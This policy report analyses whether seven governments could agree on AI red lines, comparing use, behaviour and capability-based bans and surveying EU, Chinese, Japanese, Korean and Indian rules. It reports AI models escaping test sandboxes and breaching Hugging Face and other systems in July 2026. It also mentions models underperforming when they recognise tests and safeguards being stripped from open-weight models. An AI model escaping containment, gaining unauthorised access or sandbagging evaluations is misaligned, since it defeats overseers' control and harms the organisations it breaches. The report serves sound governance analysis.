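# Could the EU, China, Japan, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea Agree on Red Lines for AI?

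## What AI red lines are and why these seven governments matter

An AI red line is a limit on artificial intelligence that governments agree nobody may cross, whatever the benefit. Most AI regulation, by contrast, lets a developer go ahead after assessing a risk and reducing it. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign that began in 2025, reserves the term for uses or behaviours of AI "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". The usual candidates are help with weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop.

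Some limits of this kind already exist in domestic law. The European Union, for example, prohibits a list of AI practices. No treaty sets such limits worldwide for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Seven governments might agree on some: the European Union (counted as one), China, Japan, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea. How hard it would be for them to agree on a limit depends a good deal on how they word it.

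### Three ways to word a ban

A use-based line forbids people from doing something with AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. A behaviour-based line forbids an AI system from doing something itself, such as copying itself without permission. A capability-based line forbids building or releasing a model that can do a specified dangerous thing, even if it never does. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the AI policy website of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, sorts red lines into uses and behaviours only. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, in which the non-profit The Future Society records an expert meeting held in London in December 2025, also includes capabilities.

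A ban on AI help with biological weapons could take any of these forms.

| Form | Wording | Who has to obey | When a breach shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-based | Nobody may use AI to develop a biological weapon. | Every user of AI | Afterwards, when investigators find the weapon or the attempt |
| Behaviour-based | No AI system may give an unauthorised user practical help with a biological weapon, whatever its instructions. | The developer, who has to build the system that way | When a tester or a user gets such help out of the system |
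| Capability-based | Nobody may release a model that would substantially raise a person's ability to make a biological weapon. | Whoever wants to release the model | Before release, if the tests bring out what the model can do |

The use-based version is the easiest to sign because biological weapons are already illegal, and the ban would only add AI to the forbidden means of making them. But it works mainly through punishment, and a contagious pathogen could spread before anyone is punished.

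Under the behaviour-based version, the developer would have to prove in advance that the system refuses. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* says that developers probably cannot do this for many systems built on large language models. Engineers often cannot trace why such a model produces a given output. A low average failure rate also proves little, because people trying to defeat the safeguards search for the rare prompt that works. Proof is even harder for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Users can retrain such a model until it stops refusing, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) rates the developer's ability to mitigate misuse as "almost none". A company could therefore comply on the day of release, and someone else could use its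 model to break the ban a week later.

The capability-based version avoids that difficulty because the dangerous model is never released. But vaccine researchers can't use the model either, unless the ban allows restricted access. Someone also has to measure the capability. The experts in London suggested uplift studies, which compare the results of people working alone, people working with AI and AI working by itself. They suggested these studies for manipulation, but the method also suits weapons. The results can still mislead. The UN panel warns that models may recognise a test and underperform in it, and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

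A ban in any form needs a definition that testers can apply. The OECD article recommends starting with one case that is clearly acceptable and one that is clearly not, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. This method suits self-replication because copying is an identifiable act. "Power-seeking" is hard to define this way because a system that seeks more computing power to finish a harmless task is hard to tell from one that is gathering resources for its own ends.

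Published proposals often do not distinguish clearly between these forms. The campaign's examples include weapons of mass destruction and self-replication under "behaviours", but the wording would prohibit systems that "facilitate" the former or are "capable of" the latter. Read literally, these are closer to capability-based lines. The difference matters to a government deciding whether to sign, because a use-based line binds people in every country, while a capability-based line on frontier models applies to a handful of companies, almost all of them American or Chinese.

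### From the Beijing statement to the Global Call

Scientists from China and the West put forward an early list together. In March 2024 participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between the two groups, issued a statement in Beijing, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It contains five red lines:

- No AI system should be able to make copies or better versions of itself unless people expressly approve and take part.
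- No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

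The ban on deception protects the other red lines, because a regulator cannot enforce rules that depend on tests it cannot trust.

The scientists also outlined an enforcement scheme. Governments would register models and training runs above a threshold of computing power or capability, and developers would have to show that their systems stay within the lines. A country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its domestic rules. That last idea is the most interesting for governments with large markets and few frontier developers, because it does not require them to build anything. But the statement was not binding on any state, and it showed only that specialists on both sides could agree on a text, not that Beijing or Washington would.

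The Global Call for AI Red Lines took the idea to a wider public on 22 September 2025, the first day of the UN General Assembly's high-level week, when national leaders gather in New York. Three organisations ran it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The call's launch statement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reported more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations as signatories. By mid-2026 more than 300 people and 90 organisations had signed, but no governments. The signatories include Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and individual staff members of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Among the Chinese signatories are the computer scientist Andrew Yao,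 the policy scholar Xue Lan and the model developer Z.ai.

The organisers deliberately left the word "extinction" out of the text because they judged that most heads of state and organisations would have refused to sign a text centred on it. They wrote instead about losing "meaningful human control", a step that comes before most of the worst scenarios and that policymakers find easier to picture. They were equally cautious about the red lines themselves, giving examples but endorsing none of them. The signatories therefore agreed that red lines should exist but left open where to draw them.

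Over the following months the campaign held six workshops in five countries. Officials or other representatives from the EU, Brazil, India and Japan took part; the campaign's list of participants does not mention China, Mexico or South Korea. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the same six areas came up every time:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
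- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without human control
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

The campaign reads this as a sign of potential convergence. It is limited evidence, since the organisers chose whom to invite and it is much easier to agree on a list of worries than on wording. The London meeting, one of the six, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, who added human rights and the control of critical infrastructure to the list. The Future Society notes that the specific red lines in its record had notable support but not full consensus. The experts broadly preferred working gradually through existing coalitions and laws to seeking an ambitious new treaty. For CBRN weapons, several wanted to extend the existing conventions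 to AI, partly through court rulings, because they feared that a newly negotiated text would be weaker.

### The incidents of July 2026

An incident in July 2026 involved both loss of control and a cyberattack. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and datasets, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent belonged to OpenAI, which published a notice about the incident on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). Henrys reports in *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'* that OpenAI had been testing some of its most advanced models in what it called a "highly isolated environment". The agent got out, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems. The day before publishing that notice, OpenAI had described a separate case in which a pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site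 GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had paused that model.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic, a competitor, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, each at a different organisation, in which a model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the organisation's working systems. A misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the test environment connected, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

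A use-based ban on AI-driven attacks would have had no obvious culprit in these incidents, because nobody had set out to use AI against the organisations. A ban on releasing dangerous models would not have covered the incidents, because they happened during testing. A behaviour-based ban on unauthorised access would have applied from the moment of entry. A capability-based ban on building such models would have applied even earlier, but would also have forbidden the research. Detection was haphazard in any case. Hugging Face noticed an intruder before it knew whose it was, and Anthropic found its three cases only after a rival's admission gave it a reason to look.

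Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told reporters that his firm's agents already got similar results without the latest models. If he is right, a red line that binds only frontier developers would miss many systems with the same capabilities.

### The deadline, and what came of it

The Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Its organisers described more modest steps that governments could take by then. States could start work on a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomed red lines and invited negotiations, or a group of willing governments could issue a ministerial statement opening talks on a treaty. Either would have been a start, but well short of the enforceable limits in the call.

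Such a statement is a political declaration, which, unlike a treaty, does not legally bind the governments that endorse it. Even so, only 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit in Spain endorsed a non-binding declaration on military AI, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*. South Korea endorsed it, but China and the United States did not.

A treaty is a written agreement that legally binds the states that ratify it. A government usually signs first to show that it intends to join. Ratification is its formal consent to be bound, and in many countries parliament has to approve it. The treaty becomes binding when it enters into force, usually after a set number of ratifications. This can take years. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. A state that never ratifies a treaty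 generally has no obligations under it, so a hold-out (a state that matters to an agreement but stays outside it) can carry on as before.

By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the campaign asked for. The closest national leaders came was a September statement that 22 of them endorsed with the recent incidents in mind. The statement is not binding, sets no technical thresholds and was not signed by China, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. In late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for safeguards within another year, as Euronews reported in *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

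Guterres wanted negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons to begin in 2026, and Brazil and Mexico joined five other countries, three of them EU members, in proposing this. The talks in Geneva ended on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for the weak result. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador. By one campaigner's count, states were in their fourteenth year of discussing these weapons, and most favoured a treaty. Newer subjects, such as loss of control, are unlikely to move faster through a forum where military powers can hold up the majority.

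### Why these seven governments

The case for a smaller group begins with the United Nations panel's finding that American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose AI models. According to the panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models that year, compared with 35 in China and 13 everywhere else, so China's share of the models, about a third, was roughly double its share of the computing power. Both measures are rough, but the exact percentages matter little to the finding about leading models. The first covers only clusters that researchers know about, and the second includes models that are not at the frontier.

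China is therefore the only one of the seven that could apply a capability-based red line to frontier developers at home. It would also give up the most by doing so, particularly if the line restricted open-weight releases, where Chinese companies lead.

The other six are AI middle powers, which have no frontier developer of their own but carry weight as markets or rule-makers. Together with China they hold somewhat under half of the world's population, so any company with global ambitions would find them hard to ignore. Europe also has the Dutch company ASML, which holds at least 80% of the world market for the lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips. The six can set conditions for selling AI models to their citizens, much as the scientists in Beijing proposed, but none of this gives them a say over what a laboratory in California trains or tests.

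That would matter most if Washington stayed out, which is a real possibility. The current US administration prefers a voluntary framework for frontier developers that expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). American companies would then face the seven's rules abroad without a matching duty at home. They could comply or withdraw their products. The experts in London counted the threat of withdrawal among the main political obstacles to red lines on manipulation and children's safety. The six would also need outside help to know whether a company had complied, because most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, as the UN panel found.

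The London experts were more pessimistic about any agreement on loss of control without Washington. They regarded coordination between the United States and China as a prerequisite for a universal red line on that risk. A line agreed among the seven governments would not be universal, and it would do least to address the danger exposed by the July incidents, that a model escapes while its developer is still testing it.

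## Rules in the European Union and China

The European Union and China both have binding laws on AI and already ban some things outright. But most of these bans don't address the dangers that worry campaigners for red lines. Loss of control, cyberattacks and help with weapons come under softer rules, which in Europe are a duty to manage risk and in China are mostly official guidance.

### What the EU prohibits

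The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to anyone who puts an AI system or model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It does not apply to military, defence or national security uses. Article 5 lists the prohibited practices. The original text, which a database of AI laws reproduces as AGORA's *EU AI Act*, has eight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two more, with 2 December 2026 as their starting date. Nobody may use AI to:

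- manipulate people, by subliminal or deliberately deceptive techniques, into decisions likely to cause significant harm
- exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to the same end
- score people over time on their behaviour or personality, if the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated context
- predict that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone
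- build facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
- infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- infer race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data
- identify people live in public places for the police, except to find victims, missing persons or suspects in serious crimes, or to stop an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
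- make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent
- make child sexual abuse material

Nearly all of these are use-based red lines, although most also forbid selling a system for the prohibited use. They concern what companies, employers and police do to people. None mentions weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes from its developer.

The two newest bans are the most useful template for a negotiator. A provider breaks them by selling a system intended to make such material, or one that has no reasonable safeguards and whose design makes the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The second test is behaviour-based, since it depends on the system's output and not on the provider's intent. It also does not require the developer to prove that a model will never produce the material. The safeguards have to match the state of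 the art, and the provider has to correct reported misuse. Much of this wording would still work if the forbidden output were instructions for making a pathogen. The standard would probably have to be stricter, though, because a safeguard that fails once in ten thousand attempts may be tolerable for images but not when a failure could cause a pandemic.

The EU can also move quickly when a harm is visible. In January 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, began investigating the platform X over sexual images linked to its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The new bans became law in July.

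A company that breaks an Article 5 ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that about a year after the first bans began to apply, no authority had announced any action under them. Many different national bodies were responsible for enforcement. Hungary, meanwhile, passed a law in March 2025 that lets police use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, including Pride marches.

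### The EU's duties on the most capable models

The Act deals with frontier models under a separate heading, general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. A common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for each token (a fragment of text), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, yet the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o on many benchmarks. The automatic trigger therefore misses developers who train efficiently, although the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold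 or change the threshold.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. The Act does not name a level of danger at which the developer must stop. The closest provision is Article 93, which lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for social scoring is more than twice as high.

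More specific limits appear in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities and harmful manipulation. Each company sets its own limits by defining tiers of capability for each risk and deciding in advance how much risk it will accept. If a model's risk exceeds that level, the company must not release it until it has reduced the risk.

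The Code is voluntary. The Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", and following one does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. A company that does not sign still has the duties in the Act and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

It is unclear whether any of these rules would have covered the escapes of July 2026. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and its definition of general-purpose models leaves out those still in development. However, developers of models with systemic risk must assess risks that stem from "development", and the duty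 to notify can begin before training ends. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use of a model also counts as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service for others. A laboratory that was only testing a model would have a good argument that the Act did not yet apply.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could investigate and fine companies only from 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. It can demand documents and commission independent evaluations, with access to source code if necessary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI.

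The Omnibus left them intact. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the existing bans and the duties on general-purpose models kept their dates. The Omnibus postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as AI that sorts job applicants or controls a medical device. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said they delayed them because technical standards were late and national authorities were unprepared. The Omnibus also gave providers of generative systems on the market before August 2026 four more months, until 2 December 2026, to mark their output as artificial.

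The Omnibus strengthened enforcement in one respect. The AI Office now supervises most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, along with AI inside the largest platforms and search engines. This means that one regulator enforces both the Article 5 bans and the duties on the model for a chatbot like Grok or ChatGPT.

### China's rules

China regulates AI largely as part of the internet, through the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship. The main text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The measures apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not to companies, universities or other bodies that develop or use it without doing so.

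Article 4 of the Measures requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids content that incites subversion of state power, endangers national security, harms the country's image or encourages separatism. It also forbids terrorist, violent and obscene content, ethnic hatred, and harmful false information. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report it to the authorities.

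A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots, needs a security assessment and must register with the CAC. Registration is formally a filing, but it works much like a licence because a public chatbot cannot lawfully operate without it. By the end of March 2025 the CAC had registered 346 services.

A February 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, describes the assessment. It lists 31 risks and requires developers to have at least 2,000 test questions that cover them. At least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of 1,000 questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set of legitimate questions, on subjects such as China's political system and history, so that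 developers cannot pass by making a model refuse everything. A recommended national standard with similar requirements took effect in November 2025.

The 31 risks concern political and other illegal content, discrimination, commercial misconduct, personal rights and unreliable answers. The 2024 document also tells developers to watch for systems that might deceive people, replicate or modify themselves, or help with malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of this. Unlike the EU, China routinely checks what models produce before the public can use them, but it checks mainly for the 31 risks.

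Labelling rules followed on 1 September 2025. Providers must attach visible or audible labels to AI-generated content that might mislead people, and add another label to the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata for this label, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. A mandatory national standard sets the technical details.

China's legislature brought AI into national statute in October 2025 by amending the Cybersecurity Law, with effect from 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives regulators a basis for later rules but does not itself prohibit anything. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches to 10 million yuan (about €1.2 million), which is trivial for a large developer compared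 with a fine of 3% of turnover. The power to suspend a service is the stronger sanction.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 gives the fullest treatment of frontier risks. China's national cyber emergency centre and other bodies published it in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance, but it is not law. The framework warns that models learn the basic theory of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from their training data, and that extremists could use this knowledge and get around existing controls. It does not rule out a loss of control in which an AI system suddenly becomes much more capable, acquires outside resources, copies itself and competes with people for power. Its remedies include keeping sensitive weapons data out of training and building in ways for people to halt a system in an emergency. It does not set a capability threshold or require a developer to withhold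 a model.

### Where the two sets of rules meet and where they clash

| Subject | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images without consent, child abuse material | Bans systems made for it or lacking reasonable safeguards | Bans obscene output and the forging of a person's likeness |
| Manipulation of users | Bans it where significant harm is likely | Bans recommendation algorithms that induce addiction or overspending |
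| Marking AI content | Binding | Binding |
| Social scoring | Banned | The state practises some forms of it |
| Facial recognition in public | Bans live police use, with exceptions | Allowed where public security requires it |
| Content that opposes the government | No AI-specific ban | Banned |
| CBRN weapons, loss of control | Binding duty to reduce risk; details in a voluntary code | Guidance |

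EU and Chinese rules match most closely on sexual images. China's Civil Code already forbids using technology to forge someone's likeness, and its law on the protection of minors bans sexual material involving children. An agreement on this subject would require little change from either side, but for the same reason it would provide little evidence about whether they could agree on frontier models.

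The EU and China are closer on social scoring than is often assumed, though it looks like their sharpest conflict. China has no single national score for each citizen. It has blacklists, the best known of which stops people who defy court judgments from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets, and some cities have run their own points schemes. Keeping a list of debtors hardly requires AI, so much of the system might fall outside a ban worded like the EU's. In 2021 China joined the other members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, in adopting a recommendation against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. This committed China to little, because the recommendation is not binding and does not define either term.

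Agreeing on surveillance would be harder. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from Xinjiang and found that the system behind it flagged people for lawful behaviour, such as using too much electricity. The EU's bans on predicting crime from profiling alone and on inferring ethnicity from faces are aimed at practices of this kind. China's rules on facial recognition, in force since June 2025, mainly restrain companies. They forbid facial recognition cameras in places such as hotel rooms and changing rooms, and give people the right to prove their identity in other ways. Beijing is unlikely to sign a text that condemns its police, and European governments, which kept an exemption for national security, might not want foreign scrutiny of their own police either.

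The clash over political content also complicates any shared ban on mass manipulation, one of the six areas that came up at every workshop of the Global Call. European law treats manipulation as an injury to the person whose decision is distorted. Chinese law also treats persuasion as a threat to the state. A shared ban on "manipulation" could therefore give Chinese censorship an international justification, while Europeans believed they had agreed to protect voters and consumers.

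Weapons and loss of control do not raise this difficulty. The EU's Code and China's Framework describe much the same dangers, and neither side's political system depends on permitting them. China's Biosecurity Law already prohibits developing biological weapons by any means. The two texts differ in legal force, because the Code spells out a binding duty and the Framework does not. To match the EU, China would have to make its advice binding on its own developers. For weapons, it could do this by adding questions to the tests in its existing registration process. Loss of control would need a different kind of test, because a model's answers to questions reveal little about what an agent does when it uses a computer unsupervised.

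### Open-weight models

The AI Act exempts developers of open-weight models from writing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, provided the licence is free and open. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption ends when a model carries systemic risk, and its developer then has the same duties as the developer of a closed model.

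The rules work less well after a model is released. The European Commission explains that someone who fine-tunes a model becomes its provider only in exceptional cases, and its guidelines suggest a cut-off of roughly a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less than that, so the person who does it would normally not have a provider's duties. The Commission's power to recall a model is also of little use once thousands of people have downloaded it.

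China's Measures regulate services rather than model weights. A Chinese company that runs a public chatbot on an open-weight model has to register the chatbot. As the text is written, publishing the weights for foreigners to download does not count as serving the public in mainland China. Framework 2.0 warns that flaws in an open model spread to the products built on it and that criminals can retrain it. But the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 promotes open-source AI communities with international reach. A binding limit on open weights would thus conflict with the government's industrial strategy as well as reduce company profits.

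### Do EU rules spread by themselves?

If European rules spread without any treaty, the seven might not need to agree on much. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, named this process the Brussels effect, in which companies adopt EU standards worldwide because running two versions of a product costs more than running one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a dispute over whether the effect applies to AI.

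Christoph (2026) argues that the EU's AI rules mostly do not spread to other countries as the GDPR, its data protection law, did. To comply with the GDPR, companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process data, and keeping a weaker system for other countries then made no economic sense. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents, giving Europeans full risk assessments and everyone else the minimum. This adds little cost, because most of the expense is in building the model. Iradukunda (2025), however, argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself. Making a different model for each market would cost too much, so companies that sign the Code follow it worldwide.

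The two positions are closer than they look, since Christoph makes an exception for frontier models if the EU's requirements force changes to the model. Whether a safety measure reaches customers outside the EU then depends largely on whether it changes the model itself. If a developer removes dangerous biology from the training data, customers everywhere get a model trained without it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests also affects customers everywhere by default, although making a second version with looser refusals would cost far less than training a second model from scratch. Filters and identity checks run on the company's servers, so the company can vary them by country. Risk reports and incident notices go to Brussels and protect other countries only if somebody passes the information on.

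A company can also keep its model out of Europe. Meta did this in 2025 with its open-weight Llama 4 models, whose licence did not grant people and companies based in the EU the right to use them. The rest of the world got the models without any European conditions.

DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, avoided topics that Beijing censors even when people ran it on their own computers abroad. The restriction was built into the weights, much as Iradukunda would predict. Within a month, the American company Perplexity had retrained the model to answer questions on those topics and published the new version. A safety measure in an open-weight model would spread with the model just as easily, but someone could remove it by the same method. Safeguards in closed models are harder to remove because the developer keeps the weights.

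Even where companies behave alike, European law may not be the cause. Several American laboratories had published their own rules for dangerous capabilities before the Code existed. Anton Leicht, whose critique Schwab and colleagues also discuss, argues that the EU's technology rules were effective abroad when few politicians were paying attention, but that politicians now pay attention to AI. He considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. If companies come to expect no fines, they have less reason to design their models to comply with the Code, in Europe or elsewhere.

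Other governments could copy the law instead of waiting for companies to apply it abroad, but they have not copied its most important duty for frontier models. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, which did not include China, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

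## Rules in Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and Mexico

None of these five countries has a law that sets a level of danger at which an AI developer must stop. South Korea comes closest, with a statute that singles out the most powerful models by the computing power used to train them. But when the law took effect in January 2026, the government believed no model in the world met its criteria. Most of the bans the five countries enforce concern deepfakes, especially fake sexual images and fake election material.

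| Country | Main instrument | Legal force | Duty on those who build models | Duty to report incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Statute without penalties | Cooperate with government policy | Public bodies and their suppliers only |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Binding, but no fines until 2027 at the earliest | Assess and reduce risks, for the very largest models | None in the Act |
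| India | AI Governance Guidelines | Advisory | None that binds | Cyberattacks and certain crimes |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Still in Congress | Proposed | Proposed; courts already have one |
| Mexico | Competing bills | Proposals | Proposed in some bills | No general duty |

### Japan

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it was fully in force by that September. It mainly promotes the development and use of AI. It created a headquarters under the prime minister and called for a national AI plan, which the cabinet adopted that December. It also tells companies to cooperate with government policy. The act has no bans or fines, but when AI damages people's rights, officials can investigate and give the company guidance.

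The Japanese government was worried that the country used too little AI. In an official survey for the 2023 fiscal year, about 9% of people in Japan had tried generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China.

Schwab and colleagues found 25 Japanese provisions on general-purpose AI, none of them in binding law. The firmest are in a 2026 guideline on how the government buys generative AI. Suppliers must complete check sheets on testing, and officials verify a system before release and after a major model update. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The expert cited the security screening of telecommunications suppliers, which the government introduced as guidance without naming the supplier it had in mind.

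The lack of penalties therefore matters less in Japan than it would elsewhere, at least for companies that depend on a ministry's goodwill. The pressure on an American laboratory is probably weaker, since it could lose the Japanese government as a customer and still sell to everyone else. Similarly, public bodies and their suppliers have to report AI incidents to the state, but a developer that sells only to private customers does not. Japan's AI Safety Institute can test a model but cannot make anyone change it.

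### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers generative AI, "high-impact" systems and "high-performance" models, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Providers of generative AI must label realistic fakes visibly and may mark other output in its metadata. Systems that make decisions without human intervention in sectors such as energy, transport and finance count as high-impact and carry extra duties, although officials said in January that no domestic service yet qualified. The Act also sets safety duties for high-performance models.

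Schwab and colleagues explain that South Korea counts a model as high-performance only if its training used at least 10^26 operations, it is state of the art, and it poses a sufficiently severe risk. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's, so the developer of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would have special duties in the EU but not in South Korea. By the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × training tokens, a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token would reach the South Korean threshold after about 17 trillion tokens and the EU's after 1.7 trillion. The EU also presumes that a model above its threshold carries systemic risk unless the developer can show otherwise, while in South Korea the model must still meet the other two conditions.

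Outside estimates put the training of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at several times 10^26 operations. If those estimates are right, the other two conditions explain why Korean officials thought that no model qualified. The developer of a qualifying model would have to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the science ministry. The developer would not have to withhold the model, however serious the risks it found.

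South Korea has deliberately kept enforcement light. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), and a company pays it only if it ignores an order to correct a breach. The government has also promised not to investigate or penalise anyone during the first year, and it may extend that period. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a local representative. *Could you be fined for AI content?* (Cho, 2026) gives one threshold as worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won (about $680 million). For a company at that threshold, the maximum fine would be 0.003% of annual revenue.

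The Act creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. Under voluntary guidelines, financial companies should tell their supervisor immediately about an AI incident that might spread through the financial system, even if it has not happened yet. In July 2026 the government was consulting on a notice for operators of high-performance models, and this notice might fill part of the gap.

South Korea's outright bans are in laws other than the AI Basic Act. Since 2024 it has been a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes as well as to make them, and nobody may campaign with deepfakes in the 90 days before an election. These laws respond to a visible problem. Police recorded 3,411 online sexual crimes in the year to October 2025, about 1,200 of them involving deepfakes, Cho reports. The AI Basic Act, by contrast, is meant to help the domestic industry grow. Amendments that took effect in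 July 2026 require public institutions to consider AI products first when they buy, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Companies were still asking at that point how to tell whether a system is high-impact.

Unlike the other four countries, South Korea can change which models its AI duties cover without a new act of parliament, because the threshold is in an enforcement decree that the government can amend. If the seven governments agreed on a capability-based line, South Korea could probably extend its existing duties to more models fairly quickly, but it would need new legislation to gain the power to stop a release.

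### India

India tried something close to a licence for new models and dropped it within two weeks. On 1 March 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling companies to get its permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. Start-up founders and investors protested, and on 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory and asked companies to label such models instead.

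The AI Governance Guidelines, which the ministry published in November 2025, reflect that experience. They include "innovation over restraint" as a principle and conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now because existing laws can deal with most harms. To guard against loss of control, they recommend human approval before a system takes a critical action on its own and tests of whether people can still control it. But the guidelines are advice, and India's AI Safety Institute has no power to enforce them. The government is also spending more than $1 billion on a national AI programme that includes subsidised computing power for the start-ups that opposed the licence.

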